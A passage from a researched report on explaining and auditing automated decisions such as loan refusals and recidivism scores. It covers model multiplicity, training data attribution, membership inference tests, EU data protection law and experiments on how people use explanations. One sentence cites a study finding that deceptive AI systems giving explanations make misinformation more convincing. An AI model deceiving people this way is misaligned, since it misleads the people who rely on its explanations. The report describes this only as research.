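where ε is how much higher a competitor's error rate may be. Two models can give one person different decisions only if one of them is wrong about that person, so accurate models have less room to disagree. With 18 errors in 100 and ε at zero, the limit is 36%.

Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity in ProPublica's COMPAS data. Switching from the best model to one only 1% less accurate changed the predictions for over 17% of defendants, and for 44%, the prediction depended on which such model was chosen. This share can also differ by race. In the data on violent reoffending, model choice affected the predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants.

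These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the models that disagreed most. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found less disagreement for RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time, even though their weights varied considerably. Most disagreements concerned people near the cut-off.

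Switching models at random would change few predictions, but all 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people, so about 30% could have received a different prediction from a model just as good. That is not so far below the 44% in the COMPAS data, and the share might be higher if Singh and Castillo had looked at more of the possible models. They required that adverse facts never lower a risk score, and kept only models with similarly small differences in error rates between groups. Both conditions may have removed models that would have disagreed.

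An organisation can also change people's results without meaning to. Training a neural network usually starts from random values and takes the records in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that some patients' medical predictions depend on the seed.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared the effect of changing the random seed with that of training on different random portions of the data. For an image classifier, changing the seed produced 3.43 times as much variance in the output as changing the data. For two language tasks, the ratios were only 0.19 and 0.39. These were not lending models, but if a refusal does depend on the seed, searching the training records will not reveal a reason for it.

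### What disagreement proves about one refusal

Suppose the bank retrains its model 100 times, varying only choices it had no strong reason to make one way, such as the seed. Thirty versions approve the applicant and 70 refuse her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 versions are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general result:

Pr(wrong decision) ≥ min(p, 1 − p)

Here p is the share of versions that approve her, and the probability is for a version drawn at random. The result assumes the bank has her correct data and no good reason to prefer the version it deployed.

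The refusal could still be right and the 30 approvals wrong. But if the versions split almost evenly, the bank would struggle to defend its refusal as a reliable finding about her.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people how much the models disagree in their case. They want the comparison models drawn at random and without regard to the person's data, which would make it harder for a bank to pick models that support its decision. The applicant could not measure this disagreement with the training data alone. She would also need the training code, the settings and the standard the bank used to choose its model.

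*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) proposes measuring the range of risk estimates that competing models give one person. If a loan applicant's estimates run from 6% to 14% and the bank's cut-off is 10%, the bank could have a person examine her case instead of relying on the model.

Singh and Castillo instead propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the comparable models produces. In their test, this method classified 71.2% of people correctly, compared with 64.6% for single models built without searching for smaller differences between groups. It wrongly flagged 27.8% of those who did not reoffend, down from 43.0%, but missed 31.1% of those who did, up from 17.0%. They justify the trade-off partly by the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. A bank has no such duty to applicants, and approving everyone whom at least one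 model would approve could be expensive.

### Tracing a decision back to past records

Training data attribution estimates which records most influenced one output. The basic idea is to remove a record, retrain the model and see how that output changes.

In the example of 100 borrowers, suppose the bank's software considers only the income rule and the savings rule, uses whichever is more accurate, and breaks ties at random. An applicant with only a high income then has a 50% chance of approval. Deleting one past borrower who had only a high income and repaid leaves the income rule correct for 81 of the remaining 99 borrowers and the savings rule correct for 82. The software then always chooses the savings rule and refuses the applicant.

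Deleting that borrower's record would have raised her chance of approval by 50 percentage points. Deleting any one of nine other records would have had the same effect, and deleting any one of another ten would have guaranteed her approval, so it would be misleading to single out one past borrower as the cause of her refusal.

Testing every record in this way requires retraining the model once per record, which is impractical for a large data set. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) adds that random variation between training runs often hides the effect of removing a single record. Researchers can average over many runs, but this multiplies the number of retrainings.

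Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training record z on the model's output for a case a:

I(z, a) = ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L measures the model's error, and the gradient ∇L shows how that error changes as each parameter changes. If the gradients for z and a point the same way, learning from z also makes the model better at predicting the chosen outcome for a. The matrix H describes the curvature of the average error across the training data. Its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the estimated effect on parameters that the rest of the data tightly constrain. If a is the applicant and the chosen outcome is default, a positive score means z pushed the model towards predicting that she would default.

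This works well for some ordinary credit models. In the earlier model with three weights and the constant b, H is only a 4 × 4 table. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) note in *MAGIC* that influence functions give accurate estimates for logistic regression and similar models, whose training error has a single minimum.

Neural networks usually break the formula's assumptions because their training rarely stops at a true minimum and the error surface may curve downward in some directions. Common corrections make the calculation possible but change what it measures. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that the result can still be meaningful when it differs from the effect of removing a record and retraining.

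The formula also requires a lot of computation for large models. With a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so researchers compress the gradients and approximate H. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used such methods on a language model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million examples for fine-tuning, which adapts a model after its main training. They could answer new queries without recalculating the gradients for all the examples. This makes attribution faster at that scale, but it does not show that the scores identify the right records.

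### Whether attribution finds the right records

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this on small language models. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain fact or grammatical pattern, retrained the model, and kept the cases where it could no longer do something it had done before. A good attribution method should rank the removed sentences near the top.

In the best result for one grammatical pattern, 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it, but the best result for another pattern was 30%. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both the city and the country. With one leading method and a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two. Many of the other results were indirectly relevant, so the rankings were not random. Even so, Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions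 could lead to unwarranted blame.

Tracing a fact to the training documents that taught it is harder when many documents repeat it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a fairly small language model, so that they knew which documents had taught each fact. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. An ordinary keyword search did well in both cases because the documents and questions shared distinctive words.

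Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the methods averaging scores over a whole document when only a few words carried the relevant information. When they counted only the highest-scoring words and changed the error measure, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, so the failure can be at least partly fixed. Neither study tested loan records, where thousands of similar borrowers may all support the same pattern. If repetition has the same effect there, attribution would work poorly for the most common reasons for refusal.

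The seed sets a further limit. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected error of any attribution into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

The error in predicting a retrained model's output from its training data has two parts. A better method can reduce the first. The second is random variation between training runs, which Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) call "unattributable" to data in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They therefore propose predicting the whole range of possible outputs. Some records change how widely the outputs vary without changing their average.

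For an applicant, the model that refused her matters more than the average over hypothetical models. If the bank in the example had happened to choose the savings rule, deleting the borrower who had only a high income would not have changed her refusal. Ilyas and Engstrom address this by fixing the seed and the order of the records, then calculating influence through the entire training process. They tested the method by removing random groups of 1% of the training data. For an image classifier, its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the true results, compared with 0.25 for older methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing.

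These results are impressive, but they concern random groups of records and do not show that the method can identify the individual records behind a refusal. Accuracy also fell when the researchers removed as much as 20% of the data. Each output took three to five times as much computation as training the model. A bank could do this for a small network, but not for thousands of outputs from a large one. The method also only works on models trained by small, smooth adjustments, so it does not suit decision trees.

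An outsider would struggle to check the provider's attribution. The standard test involves retraining the model on many random portions of the data, often with five seeds for each. Vary and colleagues reproduced the test's scores with a half to a fifth as many retrainings, but a regulator would still need the provider's data, code and computing power. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

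For large language models, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still describe finding the most influential training data as a "fundamental open problem". Even perfect attribution would do little for the refused applicant, because a list of influential past borrowers would expose those borrowers' finances without showing that the refusal was wrong. It would be more useful to a supervisor who already suspected that a batch of records was false and wanted to know which decisions it had affected.

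### What the data do reveal

Training data are better evidence about a system's general faults than about one decision. They can show that some groups are missing or rare. Singh and Castillo's data covered 17,542 releases from prison, of which only 655 (3.7%) concerned women. A model could be badly wrong about women and still look accurate overall. Their data set was 17 times as large as the one used for the current version of RisCanvi, which implies that the operators trained a tool affecting thousands of prisoners on only about a thousand cases.

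Some gaps are harder to see because a bank has no repayment records for the people it refused. If its staff once rejected nearly everyone from one neighbourhood, the few borrowers from there may be unusually wealthy. A table of past loans will not show that these borrowers are unrepresentative unless the bank also describes whom it turned away.

Labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict, can also be biased. COMPAS and some similar tools use new arrests as a stand-in for new crimes. Singh and Castillo object that an arrest is not a conviction and that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. Returning to prison is also an unreliable measure, because courts can be slow and someone may go back for a crime committed before the first sentence. The researchers had to turn Catalonia's legal definition of reoffending into rules, then correct them repeatedly until the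 results matched the judgement of justice department specialists.

A column headed "reoffended" could contain arrests, convictions or returns to prison. An auditor with every record but no account of how officials produced the labels might miss this ambiguity, so a paragraph of documentation could be more useful here than the data.

Supply chain information can also reveal unlawful sources, such as personal data bought from a vendor without a legal basis. Shen and colleagues point out that querying a model cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data. A regulator that finds a breach can act without knowing how the model works. But the breach wronged the people whose data was used, and proving it would not necessarily get the applicant her loan.

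### Why representative data do not guarantee a fair model

Article 10 of the AI Act requires sufficiently representative data, partly to prevent discrimination. Shen and colleagues accept that data quality matters but argue that a representative data set is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model.

The 100 borrowers show why representative data is not enough. Suppose they represent the bank's customers perfectly, the ten with only a high income are all recent immigrants, and the ten with only savings are all pensioners. Half of each group repaid. The savings rule would refuse all ten immigrants, including the five who repaid, and approve all ten pensioners. The income rule would do the reverse. Both rules come from the same records and are equally accurate, so the unfairness comes from the choice between them.

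Training data need not be representative, because developers can compensate for an imbalance. If a group makes up 20% of applicants but only 5% of the records, they can give each of its records 4.75 times the weight of other records. Shen and colleagues note that developers can also design the training algorithm to correct for bias, which data disclosure would not reveal. Reweighting cannot supply information about people who are absent from the records, and it may give a few unusual cases too much influence.

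Singh and Castillo's training data were far from representative. They needed five years to confirm that someone had not reoffended, so for the most recent training years they could include only people who had reoffended. As a result, about 55% of the training records came from reoffenders, compared with 29% of the people in the test. Leaving out those years made the models less accurate.

Taking the lowest score from models trained on these lopsided data produced smaller differences in error rates between groups than RisCanvi did. The largest gap in the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged was 0.5 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for RisCanvi. The largest gap in the share of reoffenders missed was 5.9 points, compared with 15.0.

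The new method had smaller gaps but more false alarms. It wrongly flagged 27.8% of people who did not reoffend, against 5.2% under RisCanvi. RisCanvi's rate was low because it flagged very few people, and it missed 84.3% of those who did reoffend. An auditor could not have discovered any of this from the training data alone, without the models' predictions and a record of who later reoffended.

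## Privacy tests: what opacity hides and what disclosure leaks

The records that an auditor would check for missing groups and biased labels also contain personal information. A former borrower may want to know whether the bank trained its model on her loan, what the model infers about her, and whether the bank removed her record when she asked. Opacity makes this hard to find out. Disclosing the model or its data could answer her questions, but it could also let strangers see her debts.

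A bank customer can learn little about how an AI system uses her data by watching it from outside. Deleting her record from a database leaves the trained weights unchanged until the bank retrains the model. Some developers use "unlearning" methods, which try to remove a record's influence without full retraining, but Shen and colleagues note that these do not guarantee any change in the model's output. Inferences are even harder to see. A network might combine payment dates and purchases into an intermediate quantity that tracks illness, without anyone at the bank having named it or stored it in her file.

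### How a membership test works

Membership inference exploits the fact that models tend to be more confident about cases they have already seen. The strongest standard method is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested under conditions closer to real use. Suppose someone wants to know whether a bank trained its model on a woman who once defaulted. The tester would:

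1. Collect records similar to the bank's and train a few hundred imitation models, half of them with her record and half without.
2. Take the probability p that each imitation model gives to her true outcome, and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that saw her record and another to the rest.
4. Get φ from the bank's own model and calculate how likely that value is under each curve.
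5. Call her a member of the training data if the first likelihood divided by the second exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the bank's model gives her a 90% risk of default, so φ is about 2.2. The imitation models trained with her record average 2.0 and those trained without it average 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The bank's value is then about four times as likely if her record was in the data than if it wasn't. But if only 10% of people like her were in the data, the probability that she was rises only to about 32%.

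Researchers usually report two figures. The detection rate is the share of members a test finds while wrongly flagging a small fixed share of non-members. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

A former borrower could hardly run this test herself, because she would need the model's exact probabilities, data similar to the bank's, and a lot of computing power.

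### Results on small models

Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 imitation models for each setting. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, LiRA identified 10.3% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the photographs not used in training. The model under attack had overfitted badly, so its predictions were much more confident on training examples than on new ones. Ordinary techniques against overfitting cut the detection rate to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on other images cut it to 0.5%, and accuracy on new photographs rose from 93.6% to 97.0%.

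Shopping records are closer to loan data. On a set of 197,324 such records, techniques to limit overfitting reduced detection from 4.5% to 0.8%, but accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.2%.

These detection rates overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because the researchers set the thresholds using the target model's own data. They then took a stricter threshold from the imitation models, as a real attacker would have to, and assumed that 1% of the candidates were in the training data. For the CIFAR-10 model with protection against overfitting, on average about a third of LiRA's positive results were wrong. Repeated runs often flagged different photographs.

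Tree-based models are often used for data in tables. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, ran the LiRA attack on about 73,600 combinations of data set, model type and settings, using mostly medical data. The attack beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin in only 451 combinations at one strict false-positive limit and 97 at another. Three of the data sets covered fewer than 2,000 people, so the tests could have missed a leak affecting only a few people. Preen and Smith stress that their quick checks can show that a model is risky but cannot certify that it is safe.

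### Results on language models

Early tests on language models often compared texts from before a model's training cut-off with texts from after it, so a test could succeed just by detecting newer topics. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched the two groups on wording and, where they could, on date and quality. They ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The best attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Deliberately mismatching the groups moved AUCs by up to 0.42, enough to raise a chance-level score to 0.92. *CheckMIABench* (2026) also found that attacks had limited success on Pythia, another open family of models.

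Most of those attacks avoided training imitation models, which takes a lot of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did train them in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using more than 4,000 models to run LiRA on language models with up to a billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when a model of suitable size for its data was trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs. It reached about 0.80 for a model trained on its data ten times over.

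The most controlled experiment is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B with the chosen documents inserted. The published model was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, so it was almost exactly what the new model would have been without them.

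Even with a better comparison than any outsider would have, the main test found only 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on once, at a 1% false-positive rate. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document raised the detection rate to 31.4%. Repetition made detection much easier, and the test began to catch most scientific papers somewhere between four and eight exposures.

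At a detection rate of 3.8%, a negative result is almost no evidence that the developer did not use a document. If the probability of use starts at 50%, a negative result lowers it only to 49.3%.

Weak signals from many documents add up, as *Excess Separability* (2026) also notes about earlier research. Banaei and colleagues calculate that only 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that a developer trained on a collection. The test needs 87 pairs if it uses a more realistic comparison, the public version of the model from before that training stage. A publisher or hospital might have enough documents for this, but a borrower with one loan file would not.

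The trace also remains after further training. Banaei and colleagues trained both models to act as assistants, and 89% of the average effect remained. A company that receives a deletion request therefore cannot assume that later training on other material will remove the person's data.

### Why failed extraction proves little

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most strongly as training data, of which 713 were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. They could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. Even for the easiest, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

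The model had still learned from those texts. A regulator who fails to extract someone's record therefore cannot conclude that the developer never used it. Shen and colleagues describe this as memorising without "regurgitation". They also cite research in which models reproduced, word for word, passages that were not in their training data. A true statement about someone in a chatbot's answer therefore does not prove that the developer trained on that statement, though it may harm her whether or not the developer did.

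### When the model itself is personal data

If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to its training data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's data protection authorities issue joint guidance, rejected the view that trained models are always anonymous in Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024). Some models are never anonymous, such as one that a developer has tuned to mimic a particular person's voice. For other models, authorities must decide case by case.

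A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of obtaining their personal data is insignificant, whether by extracting it from the model itself or through answers to queries. The test covers any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A public model may therefore need stronger protection than a model that only a bank's staff can use.

The opinion puts the burden of proof on the company. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation and its own assessment that the protective measures were effective, it may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

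In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P) that the same information can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply this to data generally. By the same logic, a credit model might be personal data for the agency that still has the borrowers' files but anonymous for an independent bank that can only query it. But the bank could not treat the model as anonymous just because it lacked the skill to identify people, if it could easily hire someone to do so. The guidelines also warn that identification tends to get easier over time, so anonymous data can become personal again.

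The guidelines are a draft, and the consultation on them ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The definition is also in dispute. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* reports that a proposed reform of the GDPR would write parts of the SRB ruling into the definition, a change the EDPB opposed.

### What an explanation gives away

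Explanations can reveal the model. If the bank uses SHAP to explain the weighted sum z in its simple three-weight model, the contribution of income is

φ = w₁ × (applicant's income − average income)

Two applicants who compare their exact figures can cancel out the average by subtracting one from the other. If one earns €10,000 more and her figure is 0.3 lower, the weight is −0.3 per €10,000. As long as the two differ on every input, their explanations reveal all the weights, and one score then gives the constant b. Two applicants are enough even with 100 inputs, whereas someone using scores alone would need 101 applicants.

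Exact counterfactuals also reveal a lot, because each one marks a point on the boundary between approval and refusal. For this model, three points not on one line determine the entire boundary. Copying a complex network would take far more queries, and a letter that lists only the main reasons reveals much less.

*Transparency towards Stakeholders*, an EU training module on data protection, warns that a competitor who copied a company's pricing model could benefit from its work at a fraction of the cost. Such copying harms the company rather than the people in the training data. It could even help a bank's applicants, because an auditor with a good copy of the bank's model could run the what-if tests that the bank refuses to allow.

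The danger to past borrowers comes from explanations that point to individual records. Some counterfactual software uses a similar real person who was approved, rather than an invented one, and so shows a stranger that person's income and debts. Decision tree rules can also expose someone. If only one past borrower falls in a branch and he defaulted, anyone who recognises him from the rule learns about the default. Preen and Smith found that deep trees with very small branches were also among the most vulnerable to membership tests.

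### What protection costs

Removing names from training data is often not enough to protect people. Age, postcode, occupation and loan amount may together identify one borrower. The EDPB warns that attempts to identify people are more likely to succeed when individual records contain many precise details. Auditors need the same detailed records to check for bias.

Totals can also reveal private information. Suppose all ten borrowers with savings but no high income had defaulted, and the bank published that figure. A neighbour who knew that a woman was in this group would learn that she had defaulted. Statistics offices have long checked tables for small groups and for zeros that reveal something about everyone in a group, and Preen and Smith apply similar checks to trained models.

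One solution is to give full access only to vetted people. In trusted research environments, approved researchers analyse confidential data on secure systems, and staff check the results before release. Regulators likewise work under a duty of confidentiality. The data stay accurate, but outsiders have to trust those with access. Preen and Smith add that researchers cannot take trained models out of these environments, so others cannot reproduce their results.

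Publishing a random sample exposes fewer people, but everyone in the sample is still fully exposed. The sample may also include few or no people from rare groups. If 200 of a bank's 100,000 past borrowers are recent immigrants, a 1% sample will contain about two of them.

Differential privacy adds random noise during training or to published figures, so that no single record can change the result much. In its basic form, it guarantees for every possible set of results that

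Pr(result with her record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without her record)

and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most 2.7% of members. The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot do. Training methods for neural networks usually offer a slightly weaker version.

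The noise distorts figures for small groups the most. If a bank publishes how many borrowers in a group repaid, the standard method at ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. This is negligible in a group of 1,000, but in a group of ten, one standard deviation shifts the apparent repayment rate by about 14 percentage points. The figures are therefore least reliable for groups on which the bank already has little data.

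Adding noise during training also makes models less accurate and requires much more computation, which Jebreel and Sánchez say is why its use is limited. Reducing overfitting takes less computation but doesn't guarantee privacy. In one of Preen and Smith's examples, avoiding risky settings lowered the attack's AUC by 0.13 and the model's best AUC by only 0.005, so lenders have little excuse for skipping this step.

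Adding noise to explanations can make them misleading. Suppose debt counted 12 points against an applicant and income counted 10. If the bank added independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to each, it would rank income above debt about 39% of the time. Giving applicants their main reasons in rounded figures, and letting a supervisor see the exact figures, would protect the model with less harm to applicants.

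### "Personal data was used"

If a company discloses in general terms that it trained its model on personal data, customers who object can avoid the product, and a regulator has a reason to ask where the data came from. But a former borrower needs someone to search the training data to find out whether her loan was in it, whether the bank recorded the loan correctly, or whether the bank left it out when it retrained the model after her deletion request.

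Shen and colleagues hope that better membership inference will let people check whether a record was in the training data without access to that data. Current tests are too weak to do this for a single record. But the bank can simply look her up if it has kept the training file and some way of identifying her in it. Searching text from the web is harder because the same facts may appear in many documents in different words.

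EU law comes closer to requiring such a search than Shen and colleagues suggest. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, people can use their GDPR access rights to require whoever was responsible for the training to supply information about the personal data used.

Whether someone's record is in the training data can itself be sensitive information. Jebreel and Sánchez point out that being in a medical study may reveal that someone has the disease. The company should therefore answer only the person concerned or someone acting for her. If it tells her that her record is not there, she has to trust the company, because she cannot demand the training data needed to check, although a data protection authority can.

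## Experiments with people who receive explanations

An explanation can describe the model accurately and reveal nobody's private data, yet fail because of how people use it. A loan officer may read it and still confirm a wrong refusal, or the applicant may find it convincing and drop a valid challenge. Researchers study this in experiments that compare decisions made with and without explanations.

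Decision makers need to know when to overrule the system, because Article 13 of the AI Act calls for appropriate use, which should include rejecting wrong output. Affected people need to understand the decision, judge whether it was fair and decide whether to appeal.

### Seeing the weights but missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the three-weight loan model. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The number of inputs varied from two to eight.

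People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so transparency did help them understand it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did, even though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and set the price much too high. Participants who could see that weight corrected the price less than those who saw the model as a black box. A repeat with 750 new participants and typical American prices gave the same result.

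Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note pointing out the layout, the difference almost disappeared. In another version of the experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. A bank could copy both remedies cheaply by flagging unusual applicants and having staff record their own view before they see the score.

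Showing a busy employee a model's weights does not make her look for errors, which complicates Cynthia Rudin's case for readable models.

### What explanations add to a prediction

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations of an AI's answers with simpler information, a confidence score such as "63% sure". About 100 people in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. For the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, and participants earned the largest bonuses only if they got more than 90% right, so they had a reason not to follow it blindly.

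People working alone were right 82% of the time on beer reviews. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also received an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

Explanations of the AI's answers made people more accurate on beer reviews and law questions when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% over the confidence score when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes by themselves. In a sample of participants' comments, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% described using them to test the AI's reasoning.

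Later studies have mostly found small effects. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles about tasks with a fixed set of answers. People who received an AI's prediction and an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who received no help. They scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who received the prediction alone, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

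Even that estimate may be too high, because the studies with the soundest design and reporting found a gain of only 0.05, which was not statistically significant, while the least sound found 0.28. Feature attributions gave a gain of 0.11 and counterfactuals gave none (−0.02), but the differences between formats could be due to chance.

### More correct decisions, no more errors caught

A gain in average accuracy can also be misleading, as an experiment with 240 people shows. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), each participant judged the prices of 16 used cars with advice from an AI that was right about 12 of them. Some participants received written explanations. Some also saw two assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications.

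| | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Without separate assessments | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate assessments | 74.7% | 35.8% |

For every 100 cars, these rates give about 62 correct judgements without explanations and 65 with them. Yet the number of AI errors that people caught fell slightly, from 10 to about 9. The explanations raised accuracy because they made people agree more often with an AI that was usually right. People who always agreed with the AI would have been the most accurate, with 75 correct judgements, but would have caught none of its errors.

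A wrongly refused applicant depends on someone catching the error. The small fall with explanations could be due to chance, since each participant saw only four wrong recommendations, but nothing in the data suggests an improvement. The fall with separate assessments was statistically significant.

The effect came entirely from cars on which the two assessments agreed. For those cars, participants overruled wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they could not see the agreement. They apparently took the agreement as confirmation that the advice was right, although the AI was no more accurate when its assessments agreed. Both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. A lender that shows its staff several reasons for the same decision may give them a similar false impression that the reasons support it independently.

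Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed because they described how the AI reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. In a loan case, a list of the model's reasons has the same weakness, whereas a payslip or a call to the applicant could show that one of those reasons is false.

### When over-reliance falls

Bansal and colleagues tested a design that explained only the AI's preferred answer when the AI was confident, and added the case for the other answer when it was not. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their final accuracy did not rise because they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

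The effect of an explanation can also depend on who reads it. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of the individual prediction reduced over-reliance among people who scored low on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. The explanations increased over-reliance among people who scored high. A bank would therefore need to test an explanation on its own staff, since an average result could hide opposite effects.

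People can sometimes catch a language model's error from its explanation. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) said they treated logical fallacies as a sign that the system's decision was unreliable. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which contradictions within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. This protection depends on wrong answers coming with flawed explanations. A fluent model may produce a wrong answer with no obvious flaws in its explanation, and *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive systems that give explanations can strengthen belief in misinformation.

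*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also found that people who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. The link with explanations was weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation between people, and people who already trusted the AI may have been more likely to read its explanations. Still, the result is consistent with the car experiment, and it suggests that overseers should receive the applicant's documents along with the model's account of them.

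### Noticing bias and acting on it

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped people recognise that a model was unfair when it used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it relied on a proxy for that characteristic. In both cases, people who saw explanations made decisions that were less balanced between men and women, possibly because the explanations helped them justify the model's unfair predictions to themselves.

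Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had better results when they told people about the bias instead of leaving them to infer it. Their 48 non-expert participants decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates based on COMPAS records. They worked alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing how ethnically biased the model was. With the chart, their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they worked alone.

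The chart may have contributed little to the improvement. Daish and colleagues had balanced the AI's recommendations, so following them could have made decisions fairer even without a chart. The improvement over the same kind of recommendations without a chart was marginal. They also generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment tested how people react to a warning, not whether a real tool would give the right one. But the chart described the model as a whole, so the result modestly supports giving decision makers system disclosure as well as reasons for each case.

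Decision makers may also prefer not to see explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

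The avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, which suggests that participants were avoiding evidence of bias in particular. Real loan officers often have similar incentives. If a bank makes explanations optional for its staff, those with the most to gain from a biased model may be the least likely to open them.

### What makes a refusal seem fair

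Experiments with affected people usually describe a decision and ask how fair it seems. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) used a loan scenario and varied whether people received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the system and whether people could contest the result. People who received an explanation rated the information they were given as fairer, and those who could contest the result rated the procedure as fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes related research in which explanations narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions.

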